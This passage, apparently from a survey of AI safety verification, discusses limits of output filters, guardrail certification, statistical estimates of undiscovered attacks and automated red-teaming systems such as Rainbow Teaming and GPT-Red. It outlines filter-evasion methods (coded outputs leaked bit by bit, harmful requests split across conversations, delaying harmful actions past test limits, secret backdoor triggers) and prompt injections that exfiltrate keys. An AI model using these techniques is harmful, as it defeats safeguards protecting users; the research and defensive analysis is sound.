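The reply holds only if the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita wants a certificate for all configurations because a self-modifying system could enter one that nobody has checked. The supplier of an email assistant needs only a certificate for the model it ships and a new one for each update.

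### Encoding and splitting a forbidden output

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) also uses Rice's theorem, but its better argument, about filters that judge what a text means, works even when outputs have a maximum length. Suppose a user tells the model to answer in a code the user can undo. The coded answer gives the user the same information as the plain one, so a filter that forbids the plain answer should also forbid the coded one. But the filter has no record of which code is in use, and any harmless-looking output could be a forbidden text in some code, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

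The argument assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation of text, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter lacks the key. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the first assumption might not hold for models at the time, though they expected tools such as code interpreters to give models this ability. The argument doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues' finding that exact filters exist for outputs of limited length, because their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas the set in this argument depends on what the user can decode.

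In practice, an attacker doesn't know which outputs the filter permits and has to use a general-purpose cipher. The result often looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse. Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which this defence fails. If the filter permits even two different outputs, they can stand for 0 and 1, and the user can recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take about 8,000 requests, which a provider might well notice.

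An easier method is to split up the request. A user asks for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, where each part looks ordinary, and puts them together afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has no access to the whole program. The hackers in the Talos logs split up their projects in much this way. The user must know how the parts fit together, however. In the extreme case, a model that prints single letters supplies the parts of every forbidden text, but users can assemble them only if they already know what the text says.

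### A fixed model is a finite object

The results that rest on Rice's theorem assume that output length, running time, memory or input size is unlimited. A deployed model has fixed weights, a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and a fixed number of bits for each number it stores. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and in principle someone could run them all and record the outputs. Glukhov and colleagues concede that for real computers Rice's theorem "does not technically apply".

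This reply is correct, and it means that the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Nobody could try even the 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, so a usable guarantee would need a much faster method than trying every prompt.

Theorists have studied how fast such a method could be for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a text and classifies it, accepts any input at all. A developer faces this problem when checking whether any malicious email could get past a spam filter. The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders, but becomes decidable if input length is limited or each number has a fixed number of bits. Even then, it remains hard in the worst case. With a length limit, it is at least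 as hard as NP-complete problems, which most computer scientists think have no fast general solution. With fixed-width numbers, it can be harder still.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind of transformer and reach an even higher figure for the computation required, which they expect to grow doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. They construct small transformers whose shortest accepted input has a length on the order of 2^(2^n), or about 10^308 for n = 10. Somebody who tested only shorter inputs would conclude that the transformer accepts nothing. No real context window could hold an input that long, so this particular example can't arise in a deployed model.

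All these are worst cases, and a trained model might be easier to analyse than a transformer somebody built to be difficult. So far there is little evidence either way. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, and the examples it gives deal with robustness, or whether an answer survives changes to the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) converts transformers into a simpler kind of machine, but the method needs a table whose size grows as

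(vocabulary size)^(2θ),

where θ is a parameter that limits how much the method covers. With 100,000 tokens and θ = 10, that is 10^100 entries. The method has yet to run on a real-world transformer.

Filters can also fail because of limits on computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The models it constructs are contrived.

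The reply that models are finite also gets weaker as a model gains outside memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that one released model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, can simulate any algorithm if it may keep reading and extending a string without limit. An email assistant that keeps notes is closer to this than a chatbot that starts afresh each time. The assistant's disk is still finite, but m bits of memory have 2^m possible states, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about that many steps in the worst case.

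### Proofs about one system, and rules that block too much

Undecidability means that no single procedure can be right about every program, but it can still be possible to prove something about a particular program. Amer and colleagues mention an operating-system kernel that engineers have formally verified. Those engineers had an exact statement of what the kernel should do, whereas nobody has an exact statement of what makes an email harmless.

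The theorems also do not establish how often the difficult cases occur. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. For the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test only 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is reassuring about accidents, but an attacker who knows the limit can delay the harmful action until the test is over.

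A developer can also accept a rule that never allows anything harmful but blocks some harmless cases. Operating systems already do this with the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them and rejects any it can't prove safe. *CBCL* (2026) applies a similar idea to messages between agents. It draws on language-theoretic security, whose proponents attribute many flaws to input languages too complex for the code that checks them, and recommend simpler languages. This works when two agents can agree on a simple language, but an email assistant has to read whatever people write. A ban on named actions is easier to enforce exactly than a ban on text with certain meanings, if a monitor can see and stop every action.

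Over-blocking can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite machines with a crude rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew from three states to five. With a similar rule for protecting a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so these figures reflect the crudeness of the rules, not the effect of undecidability.

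Amer and colleagues argue that over-blocking can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. A security tool might withhold an unfamiliar idea that someone needs in order to recognise a flaw, though they present this as a possibility and not as something they observed. Similarly, an email rule that hid every message asking the user to act urgently would stop many frauds, but it would also hide a bank's warning that a fraud is under way.

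The cost may be small on average. For any pattern of ordinary use, Amer and colleagues show that some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing that ordinary users want. It passes only the permitted items in a finite collection of common outputs, although no general method can build such filters for undecidable policies. A low average error is little comfort when an attacker chooses the case. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, they get a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then

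expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is hostile, half of hostile attempts succeed, and each success causes a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is 50 cents per use, no matter how rarely the filter errs for other users.

### Certifying regions inside a guardrail classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to get past finite testing by certifying infinitely many cases at once. They worked on guardrail classifiers, which score a text for harmfulness and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A classifier of this kind turns the text into a long list of numbers x, its internal representation, and then calculates

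score = sigmoid(w · x + b),

where w and b are fixed numbers from training and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of scores.

The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one and drew a box around the resulting points. A box contains infinitely many points, but the lowest score is always at a corner. They can find that corner easily by taking, for each number in the list, the lower limit if its weight in w is positive and the upper limit if the weight is negative. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box, which certifies the classifier for the whole box.

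Every certificate failed for all three classifiers, with one large box or several smaller ones. They failed because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already scored far below the thresholds, and no box that contains such a point can pass. Simply running the classifiers on the same 10,000 texts reveals these mistakes without any geometry, so the failed certificates provide little information about untested inputs.

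Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. They used one threshold that balances misses against false alarms and another that catches all 100 toxic texts in a small test set. The second threshold was lower than the first for BERT and GPT-2 and the same for Llama. The numbers of harmless texts blocked can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

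| Classifier | Threshold | Share of fitted distribution above it | Harmless texts blocked, out of 100 | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6 | 0.070 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 3 | 0.003 |

BERT's 100% comes with blocking 59 of 100 harmless texts. The figure describes the fitted curve rather than the texts themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that every toxic text is blocked. At least one scored 0.070 and would get past the threshold of 0.13. Llama was the best classifier in ordinary tests, but its toxic texts were the hardest to enclose in a box. Its single box, drawn from 9,900 toxic texts, contained only 23 of another 100.

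The method checks only the last step of the calculation, after the network has turned the text into numbers, and nobody can turn a point in the box back into a prompt. The boxes also cover only the harms in the collection, which here was toxic language. No box would cover a request for help with a weapon or for somebody's private data until someone thought to add examples.

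## The view that what has not been found can be estimated

Testers have to stop somewhere, even if they accept that their list is incomplete. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist then at Monash University, recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so the company's researchers mostly relied on experience. Böhme thought statistics could be a better guide than experience.

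People who take this view use what testers have already found to estimate how likely the next input is to reveal something new and how many kinds of behaviour remain undiscovered, without trying to name the missing failures.

### How fuzzing works

Many testers use greybox fuzzers, which repeat a loop millions of times:

1. The tester supplies some seed inputs, such as ordinary image files for a program that opens images.
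2. The fuzzer picks a seed and changes it at random, for example by flipping bits or deleting a block.
3. The fuzzer runs the program on the changed file.
4. Extra code in the program records which branches the run took. If the run reached a new branch, the fuzzer keeps the file as another seed. This is coverage feedback.
5. A failure test checks the run. For programs written in C, a tool called AddressSanitizer forces a crash when the program misuses memory, so the fuzzer only has to watch for crashes.

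A blackbox fuzzer uses no coverage feedback and draws its inputs in the same way throughout. It usually finds new behaviour more slowly, but its results are much easier to analyse statistically.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues point out in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer "can literally run forever", though it reaches new code less and less often. By 2018 Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects. It gave each project roughly the same amount of time, because nobody could measure which ones were nearly finished.

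### Fuzzing with prompts

In outline, the same loop works for a language model. The seeds are known attack prompts, and the mutations reword them, translate them or change the story around them. But a model that gives harmful help doesn't crash, so a person, a classifier or another model has to judge each answer. Böhme warns that a statistical guarantee for ordinary software covers only the failures that the failure test can recognise, and the same limit applies here. For example, a judge that looks only for leaked passwords will miss that the email assistant has deleted an invitation.

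Testers also have no agreed measure of coverage. Tests of an ordinary program can be measured by how many of its branches they run, but every prompt to a model passes through the same network. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of its own six threat categories the attacks activate. Six well-chosen prompts could reach full coverage on this measure, and a team with twelve categories would get a different score for the same attacks.

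Finally, a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The same paper therefore reports separately how often a failure recurs in independent trials. Böhme distinguishes programs whose results vary by chance from those whose results vary because their state has changed between runs. Statistics can account for chance, and a tester can also treat the random choices as part of the input. For programs whose state changes, Böhme recommends restoring the same state before every test. With the email assistant, this means resetting the mailbox and the notes each time so that one attack doesn't affect the results of the next.

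### Counting behaviours as if they were species

An ecologist who traps insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but can estimate how many are missing from how often each caught species appears. If almost every species in the traps appears dozens of times, the ecologist has probably missed few, but if half of them appear only once, there are probably many more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to software. It treats each test input as a trapped insect and the behaviour the input triggers, such as its path through the program, as the insect's species.

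The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park that grew out of wartime code-breaking. Suppose a tester makes n + 1 attempts, all drawn independently in the same way, and picks one at random. The chance that it shows a kind of behaviour that no other attempt shows is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n + 1. Since the order of the attempts doesn't matter, this is on average also the chance that the last attempt shows a kind not seen in the first n.

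The algebra gives the same answer. If a kind has probability p, the chance of missing it n times and then seeing it is p(1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives

chance that attempt n + 1 shows a new kind = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

A kind that appears exactly once in n + 1 attempts could do so in any of n + 1 positions, so

expected number of kinds seen once = (n + 1) × Σ p(1 − p)^n.

Dividing the second expression by n + 1 gives the first, an identity that *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, also uses. A tester who has made only n attempts substitutes the count at hand:

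chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f1/n,

where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that testers can't extend a result to untested inputs without assuming something about where the errors are. The computer scientist John Rushby argued similarly in the early 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Good-Turing assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones, not that behaviour changes smoothly between inputs.

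Böhme links new behaviour to residual risk by counting "took this path and crashed" and "took this path and didn't crash" as separate species. If nothing has crashed so far, any crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. The rule of three, by contrast, uses only the number of attempts without a failure.

A second formula, called Chao1 after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many kinds exist in total. If S is the number of kinds found so far and f2 is the number seen exactly twice, then

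total number of kinds ≥ S + f1²/(2·f2).

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which shows that in large samples the expected counts satisfy f1² ≤ 2·f0·f2, where f0 is the number of kinds not yet seen. The two sides are about equal when the rare kinds are all about equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true total can be far higher than the estimate. The bound holds for the expected counts, so an estimate from a single sample can still be too high.

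Böhme illustrates both formulas with a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The fuzzer was AFL, a popular greybox fuzzer.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
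| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and the estimated total was 5,408 paths. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably nearly 1,000 paths too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. The chance of finding something new was still a sensible guide to when to stop, because six more days of fuzzing added only about 300 paths.

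### The same attempts sorted in two ways

Suppose testers automatically generate 10,000 attempted attacks on the email assistant and sort them by technique. They find 40 techniques, of which 12 appear once and six appear twice. A colleague sorts the same attempts more finely, for example by treating a fake invoice and a fake delivery notice as different kinds, and finds 300 kinds, of which 180 appear once and 45 appear twice.

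| | Broad techniques | Finer kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 40 | 300 |
| Chance that the next attempt is new | 12/10,000 = 0.12% | 180/10,000 = 1.8% |
| Estimated total, at least | 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52 | 300 + 180²/(2 × 45) = 660 |
| New kinds to expect in another 10,000 attempts | about 8 | about 142 |

The last row uses Chao1, another formula that Böhme borrows from ecology. The assistant and the attacks are the same in both columns, but the chance of something new is 15 times as high in the second, and the estimated number of kinds still missing rises from 12 to 360. If the testers treated every differently worded prompt as its own kind, the chance of something new would be 100%, and Chao1 would put the total at about 50 million. If they grouped every attack under "prompt injection", they could conclude that no kinds were missing.

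Real counts of attacks vary in the same way. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) collected attacks on language models from research papers and grouped them into 2,521 distinct groups. Its taxonomy has 507 categories at the finest level, 401 of which contain attacks from those papers. The paper calls its five top-level categories "design choices, not natural kinds".

A statement such as "we have found 40 of about 52 techniques" means little without the rules used to sort attacks into techniques. Testers can compare two models, or the same model in two months, if they apply the same rules consistently and set them before looking at the results. The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Broad categories are good enough if one fix would stop everything in each category, but they can hide a strong attack among weak ones.

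Sorting mistakes matter too, because both formulas depend on the rarest kinds. If a judge wrongly gives one attempt in 1,000 its own new label, the testers in this example get ten extra kinds seen once, and their estimate for broad techniques rises from 0.12% to about 0.22%. Biologists make such mistakes even with real species. In a study Böhme cites, experts judging whether pairs of bumblebee pictures showed the same species were right only 60% of the time.

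The two kinds of estimate also measure different things, which Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, describes as how much one could discover and how much one will discover. The totals of 52 and 660 are estimates of what unlimited testing could find, whereas the 8 and 142 are forecasts for the next 10,000 attempts. Forecasts are safer over short ranges. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the classic forecasting formula performs well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. Better formulas can forecast further, but without extra assumptions their range, measured as a multiple of the sample size, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Squaring the number of attempts therefore only about doubles that multiple.

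### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply similar ideas to machine learning in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They aim to estimate how much of a model's use will involve situations too rare in its data for anyone to rely on the model. They divide the world into states and define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. With τ = 1, this is the probability of encountering a state absent from the data, which Good-Turing estimates as f1/n.

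Their data come from wearable sensors and a hospital. They used 1,533 five-second sensor recordings of two people doing everyday activities, taken from a public dataset. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose as they refined the states, although the recordings were the same.

They then divided another set of 1,674 sensor recordings even more finely and compared it with 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With τ = 5, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both. Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that the method works across very different fields. The evidence is weak because they chose how finely to divide the recordings, and a different choice would have given a different percentage. With only 275 admissions and many possible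 diagnoses, most diagnoses could also be expected to appear fewer than five times.

Despite the paper's subtitle, *A Good-Turing Framework*, the researchers calculated these results from the observed share of each state. A state that never appeared has an observed share of zero, so the calculation gives it no weight. With τ = 1, the calculation would always give a blind-spot mass of zero.

Pal and colleagues did not test a language model, and the link they draw between rarity and error may be weaker for one. They split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy on common states and its accuracy on rare ones. The split is correct, but it doesn't imply that accuracy on rare states is poor. Language models often handle unfamiliar sentences well, and they sometimes fail on well-known attacks. Pal and colleagues also weight each state by the harm an error there could do, which would be useful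 to red teams because Good-Turing gives harmless and dangerous novelties the same weight.

### Attackers who don't draw at random

Böhme attaches several conditions to these estimates:

- They cover only inputs that the fuzzer is able to generate.
- The probability of each kind must stay roughly constant during testing.
- The same input must always produce the same kind of behaviour, unless the tester counts the random choices as part of the input.
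- The failure test must recognise the failures that matter.

The estimate covers only what the fuzzer can generate, and this is its most awkward limit for security. The 0.12% in the example is the chance that the testers' own generator produces a new technique on its next attempt, not the chance that a stranger does. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* describes residual risk as the chance of a discovery by an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. A criminal who spends a week studying one company's assistant may not fit that description.

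The chance that a generator finds a new attack can be very different from the chance that an attacker succeeds, as with a poisoned model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger. If the trigger is a long random string, a generator will almost certainly never produce it, so a tiny Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding anything new will be correct, but the person who planted the trigger will still succeed on the first attempt.

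Böhme accepts that anybody can construct a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, but replies that typical programs don't look like that. This reply works fairly well for accidents but less well for attacks, because attackers look for strange branches and ordinary users don't. Some file formats also begin with a particular code, and a fuzzer that hasn't guessed the code misses everything behind it. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

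His own experiments show that the estimated totals can be too low. He fuzzed six programs, running each test ten times for 100 hours. After six hours on OpenSSL, an encryption library, the fuzzer had found 1,041 paths on average, an estimated 86.3% of a total of about 1,200. By 100 hours it had found 1,444, and the estimated total was still rising.

The estimates look better than this across the six programs. Nobody knew the true totals, so Böhme compared the estimates from each run with that run's own estimate at 100 hours. The estimated total came within 10% of that figure in the first 12 hours for four programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. Measured this way, the error had to shrink to zero by 100 hours, however wrong the final estimate was.

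### When the search adapts

A greybox fuzzer also breaks the condition that probabilities stay constant, since every useful input it keeps makes related behaviours easier to reach. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but shortly before the sixth hour the fuzzer suddenly began finding many more. Böhme acknowledged this "adaptive bias" in 2018, but expected it to fade as discoveries became rarer and judged the estimates good enough to use with AFL.

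Böhme later took a much less favourable view. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), he, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop while the real risk was still far above the limit, and might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to get below it. The researchers proposed two new classes of estimator to deal with the bias.

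Others have suggested waiting until the bias has faded, and taking f1 = f2 as the sign that it has. In February 2026, before they had results, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They will check whether fuzzers with and without coverage feedback give matching estimates at that point. They will also generate artificial programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach, so they can compare the estimates with the true value.

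Good-Turing can also overestimate the risk when a single input touches many parts of a program. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the 100th input enters a rarely used region and touches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. Good-Turing divides the 1,021 pieces of code seen only once by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that touched at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Their correction would suit red-teaming, where one prompt may combine role-play, translation and an encoding. Testers should count that prompt once, not once for each new technique in it.

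Attackers built from language models can adapt in the opposite direction from a greybox fuzzer. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model became more successful but also more repetitive over 12 rounds. In three runs, the spread of its attacks on each target behaviour shrank by 37% to 39%, though by less after the researchers allowed for differences in length. The model also came to rely more on hypothetical framing. Someone who applied Good-Turing to the later rounds would see fewer one-off attacks because the attacker had narrowed its search, and might mistake this for evidence that little remained to find.

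*Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system for finding prompt injections that learned seven attack strategies. Two of them account for about 80% of the roughly 100 examples it stored, and two others have one example each. The system stored these examples during an adaptive search, so they are not a random sample. The formula's estimate of the chance of a new strategy, 2/100 or about 2%, therefore has no clear meaning.

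A red team could get an estimate that is easier to interpret by freezing its attacker once the attacker has finished learning. The team would then draw a fresh set of independent attempts from it, reset the assistant before each one, and sort the results by rules written beforehand. The estimate would hold for that frozen attacker and that version of the assistant.

### Uses with language models and agents

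Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, using either Good-Turing or Chao1, for red-teaming a language model in 2025 or 2026. The nearest work uses the formulas for other purposes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) asks a model the same question several times, sorts the answers by meaning, and estimates how many other meanings it might have given. The estimate helps measure how unsure the model is, but the questions aren't attacks.

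A related method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose two red teams work separately on the email assistant and find 30 and 20 failures, with 10 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's failures, so it probably found about a third of all failures, which gives a total of

30 × 20/10 = 60.

Together the teams found 40, so about 20 remain. The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than one it missed. If both teams started from the same public catalogue, they would find more of the same failures and miss the same unusual ones. With 15 failures in common, the estimated total would fall to 40. The teams would have found 35 and would think only five remained.

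*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions an earlier use of capture-recapture to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was. The study itself estimates how many actions are missing from an agent's logs. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and if they count as misses, the share falls from 97% to just under 90%.

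Simulated losses showed that the method can fail without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one of the records couldn't capture, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. Matching records without an exact identifier also made the interval less reliable. In one setting, it contained the true number 94.6% of the time when Theodoro matched records by an exact identifier, and 40.1% when Theodoro matched them by what the action did. Red teams have no exact identifier for an attack technique, so they have to match their findings by description. Theodoro concludes that an auditor has to check the method's conditions by examining how the system produces its logs, because the estimate looks equally precise whether or not those conditions hold.

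## The view that search should replace the list

People who favour search want to find a failure, fix it and look for the next one, for as long as the system is in use. They prefer this to estimating how many failures remain, because an estimate doesn't fix any of them. They don't need to list the attacks beforehand, because the searcher, usually another language model, generates them as it goes.

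*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that search should replace what it calls a "static checklist". Its search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while human experts with the same query budget found 12. The paper counts 12 new attack patterns among its findings. But the search looked only for six kinds of failure, such as leaking data and misusing tools, which the researchers had chosen in advance. In most automated red-teaming, as here, a program invents the attacks and people decide what it should look for.

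### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Many later systems build on the one that Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rainbow Teaming*. It uses quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary computing that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. The researchers drew a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. After filling the grid with simple starting prompts, the program repeats a loop:

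1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category, and then again to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. It votes several times and sees the answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position.
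6. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the old one.

A role-play prompt about planning a crime can thus become a misspelled prompt about fraud, and success in one cell helps to fill others.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two small and now old models from Meta. The researchers then filled 15 grids against the Llama 2 model and trained it to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the other three, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded.

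Testers who stopped at 0.3% would have thought the problem nearly solved. This is one of the strongest arguments for repeating the search instead of rerunning an old set of attacks. The grid had the same 100 cells both times, so the new failures were in categories the testers had already covered.

The experiments also show a tradeoff between success and variety. When the researchers removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search copied successful wording from cell to cell.

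Samvelyan and colleagues call their method open-ended. This is fair in one sense, since a more harmful answer can always displace the current one and the search never has to stop. But the grid is itself a list, fixed at ten styles and ten kinds of harm, so the program ends with at most 100 prompts however long it runs. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are "pre-defined and fixed" and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically.

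### More prompts, more attackers and fewer instructions

The limit of 100 prompts was the easiest to remove. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that a judge model scores above a threshold, instead of one per cell. Against Ministral-8B, a small open model, it collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100.

Dang and colleagues' diversity score, which measures how little the prompts overlap in wording, was about 0.84 for both methods. They calculated it for a version of their method that keeps one prompt per cell, so it can't show how varied the 10,418 prompts are. Thousands of prompts may expose thousands of problems, or only a few problems worded in different ways. They also concede that people still have to define the grid by hand, which makes it hard to adapt to harms and strategies that the taxonomy leaves out.

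Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train the attacking models. They divide the attack styles among four models and reassign them from time to time, so that each model gets styles it already tends to produce. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. The attacking models filled 96% to 98% of the grid on three target models, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% in the same comparison.

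Coverage of 96% means that at least one prompt landed in 96% of the cells, not that 96% of the attacks worked. A cell counts as filled even if the answer is fairly mild. The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, its estimated probability that the answer is unsafe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best scores in the roughly 148 filled cells added up to 102.2, an average of about 0.69 per cell.

The result also depends on which model sorts the prompts. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attack styles, the totals for the three targets fell by 2% to 10%. Their method still performed best, but they did not test a different set of categories. As with the two ways of sorting attacks on the email assistant, finer categories could turn high coverage into low coverage even if the attacks stayed the same.

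*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) drops the list of styles. The researchers give an attacking model a written safety policy, for example a definition of privacy violations, and ask for thousands of prompts that would make a target model break that policy, without suggesting any strategies. The target answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as a success only if a judge finds all five answers unsafe.

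The list of harms remains. It consists of the 14 policies of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, which is also the judge. A policy counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts for it succeed. The researchers measure diversity by taking up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy and counting the distinct topics. These are some of their results against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attacker | Policies covered, out of 14 | Average share of prompts that succeed | Average number of topics per policy |
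|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Untrained, told to avoid topics already used | 8 | 16.3% | 225 |
| Trained on a sample of successful prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained after removal of near-duplicates from a larger sample | 12 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training on successes made the attacker far more effective but slightly more repetitive. Removing near-duplicates from the training data restored the variety but made the attacker slightly less successful. This variety is in topics, though, and an attacker could in principle use the same trick on all 346.

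Two other findings favour search. Hu and colleagues trained an attacker on only nine of the policies, and it became two to four times as successful on new policies as well, although it began to overfit to the nine when given too many training examples. They can therefore add a harm to the list by writing a paragraph, but somebody still has to think of the harm. They also retrained the target on the attacks and then retrained the attacker on the new target. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate had fallen only from 48.4% to 39.4%.

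### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI published the largest experiment of this kind in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model built from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained mainly to find prompt injections. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. The training took about as much computing power as the same stage for OpenAI's recent commercial models, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run.

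The attacker learns by self-play, training against defending models that are also learning. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a user's files. The system chooses a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The place is usually a single tool reply, such as the body of an email the defender is about to read.

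The attacker then saves a draft attack to a file and calls a tool named defender_model, which inserts the draft and runs the defender. The tool returns a record of what the defender did, comments from judge models and the probabilities the defender gave to pieces of text. This feedback can help the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The attacker can also write code that tries many variants at once. In one case it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

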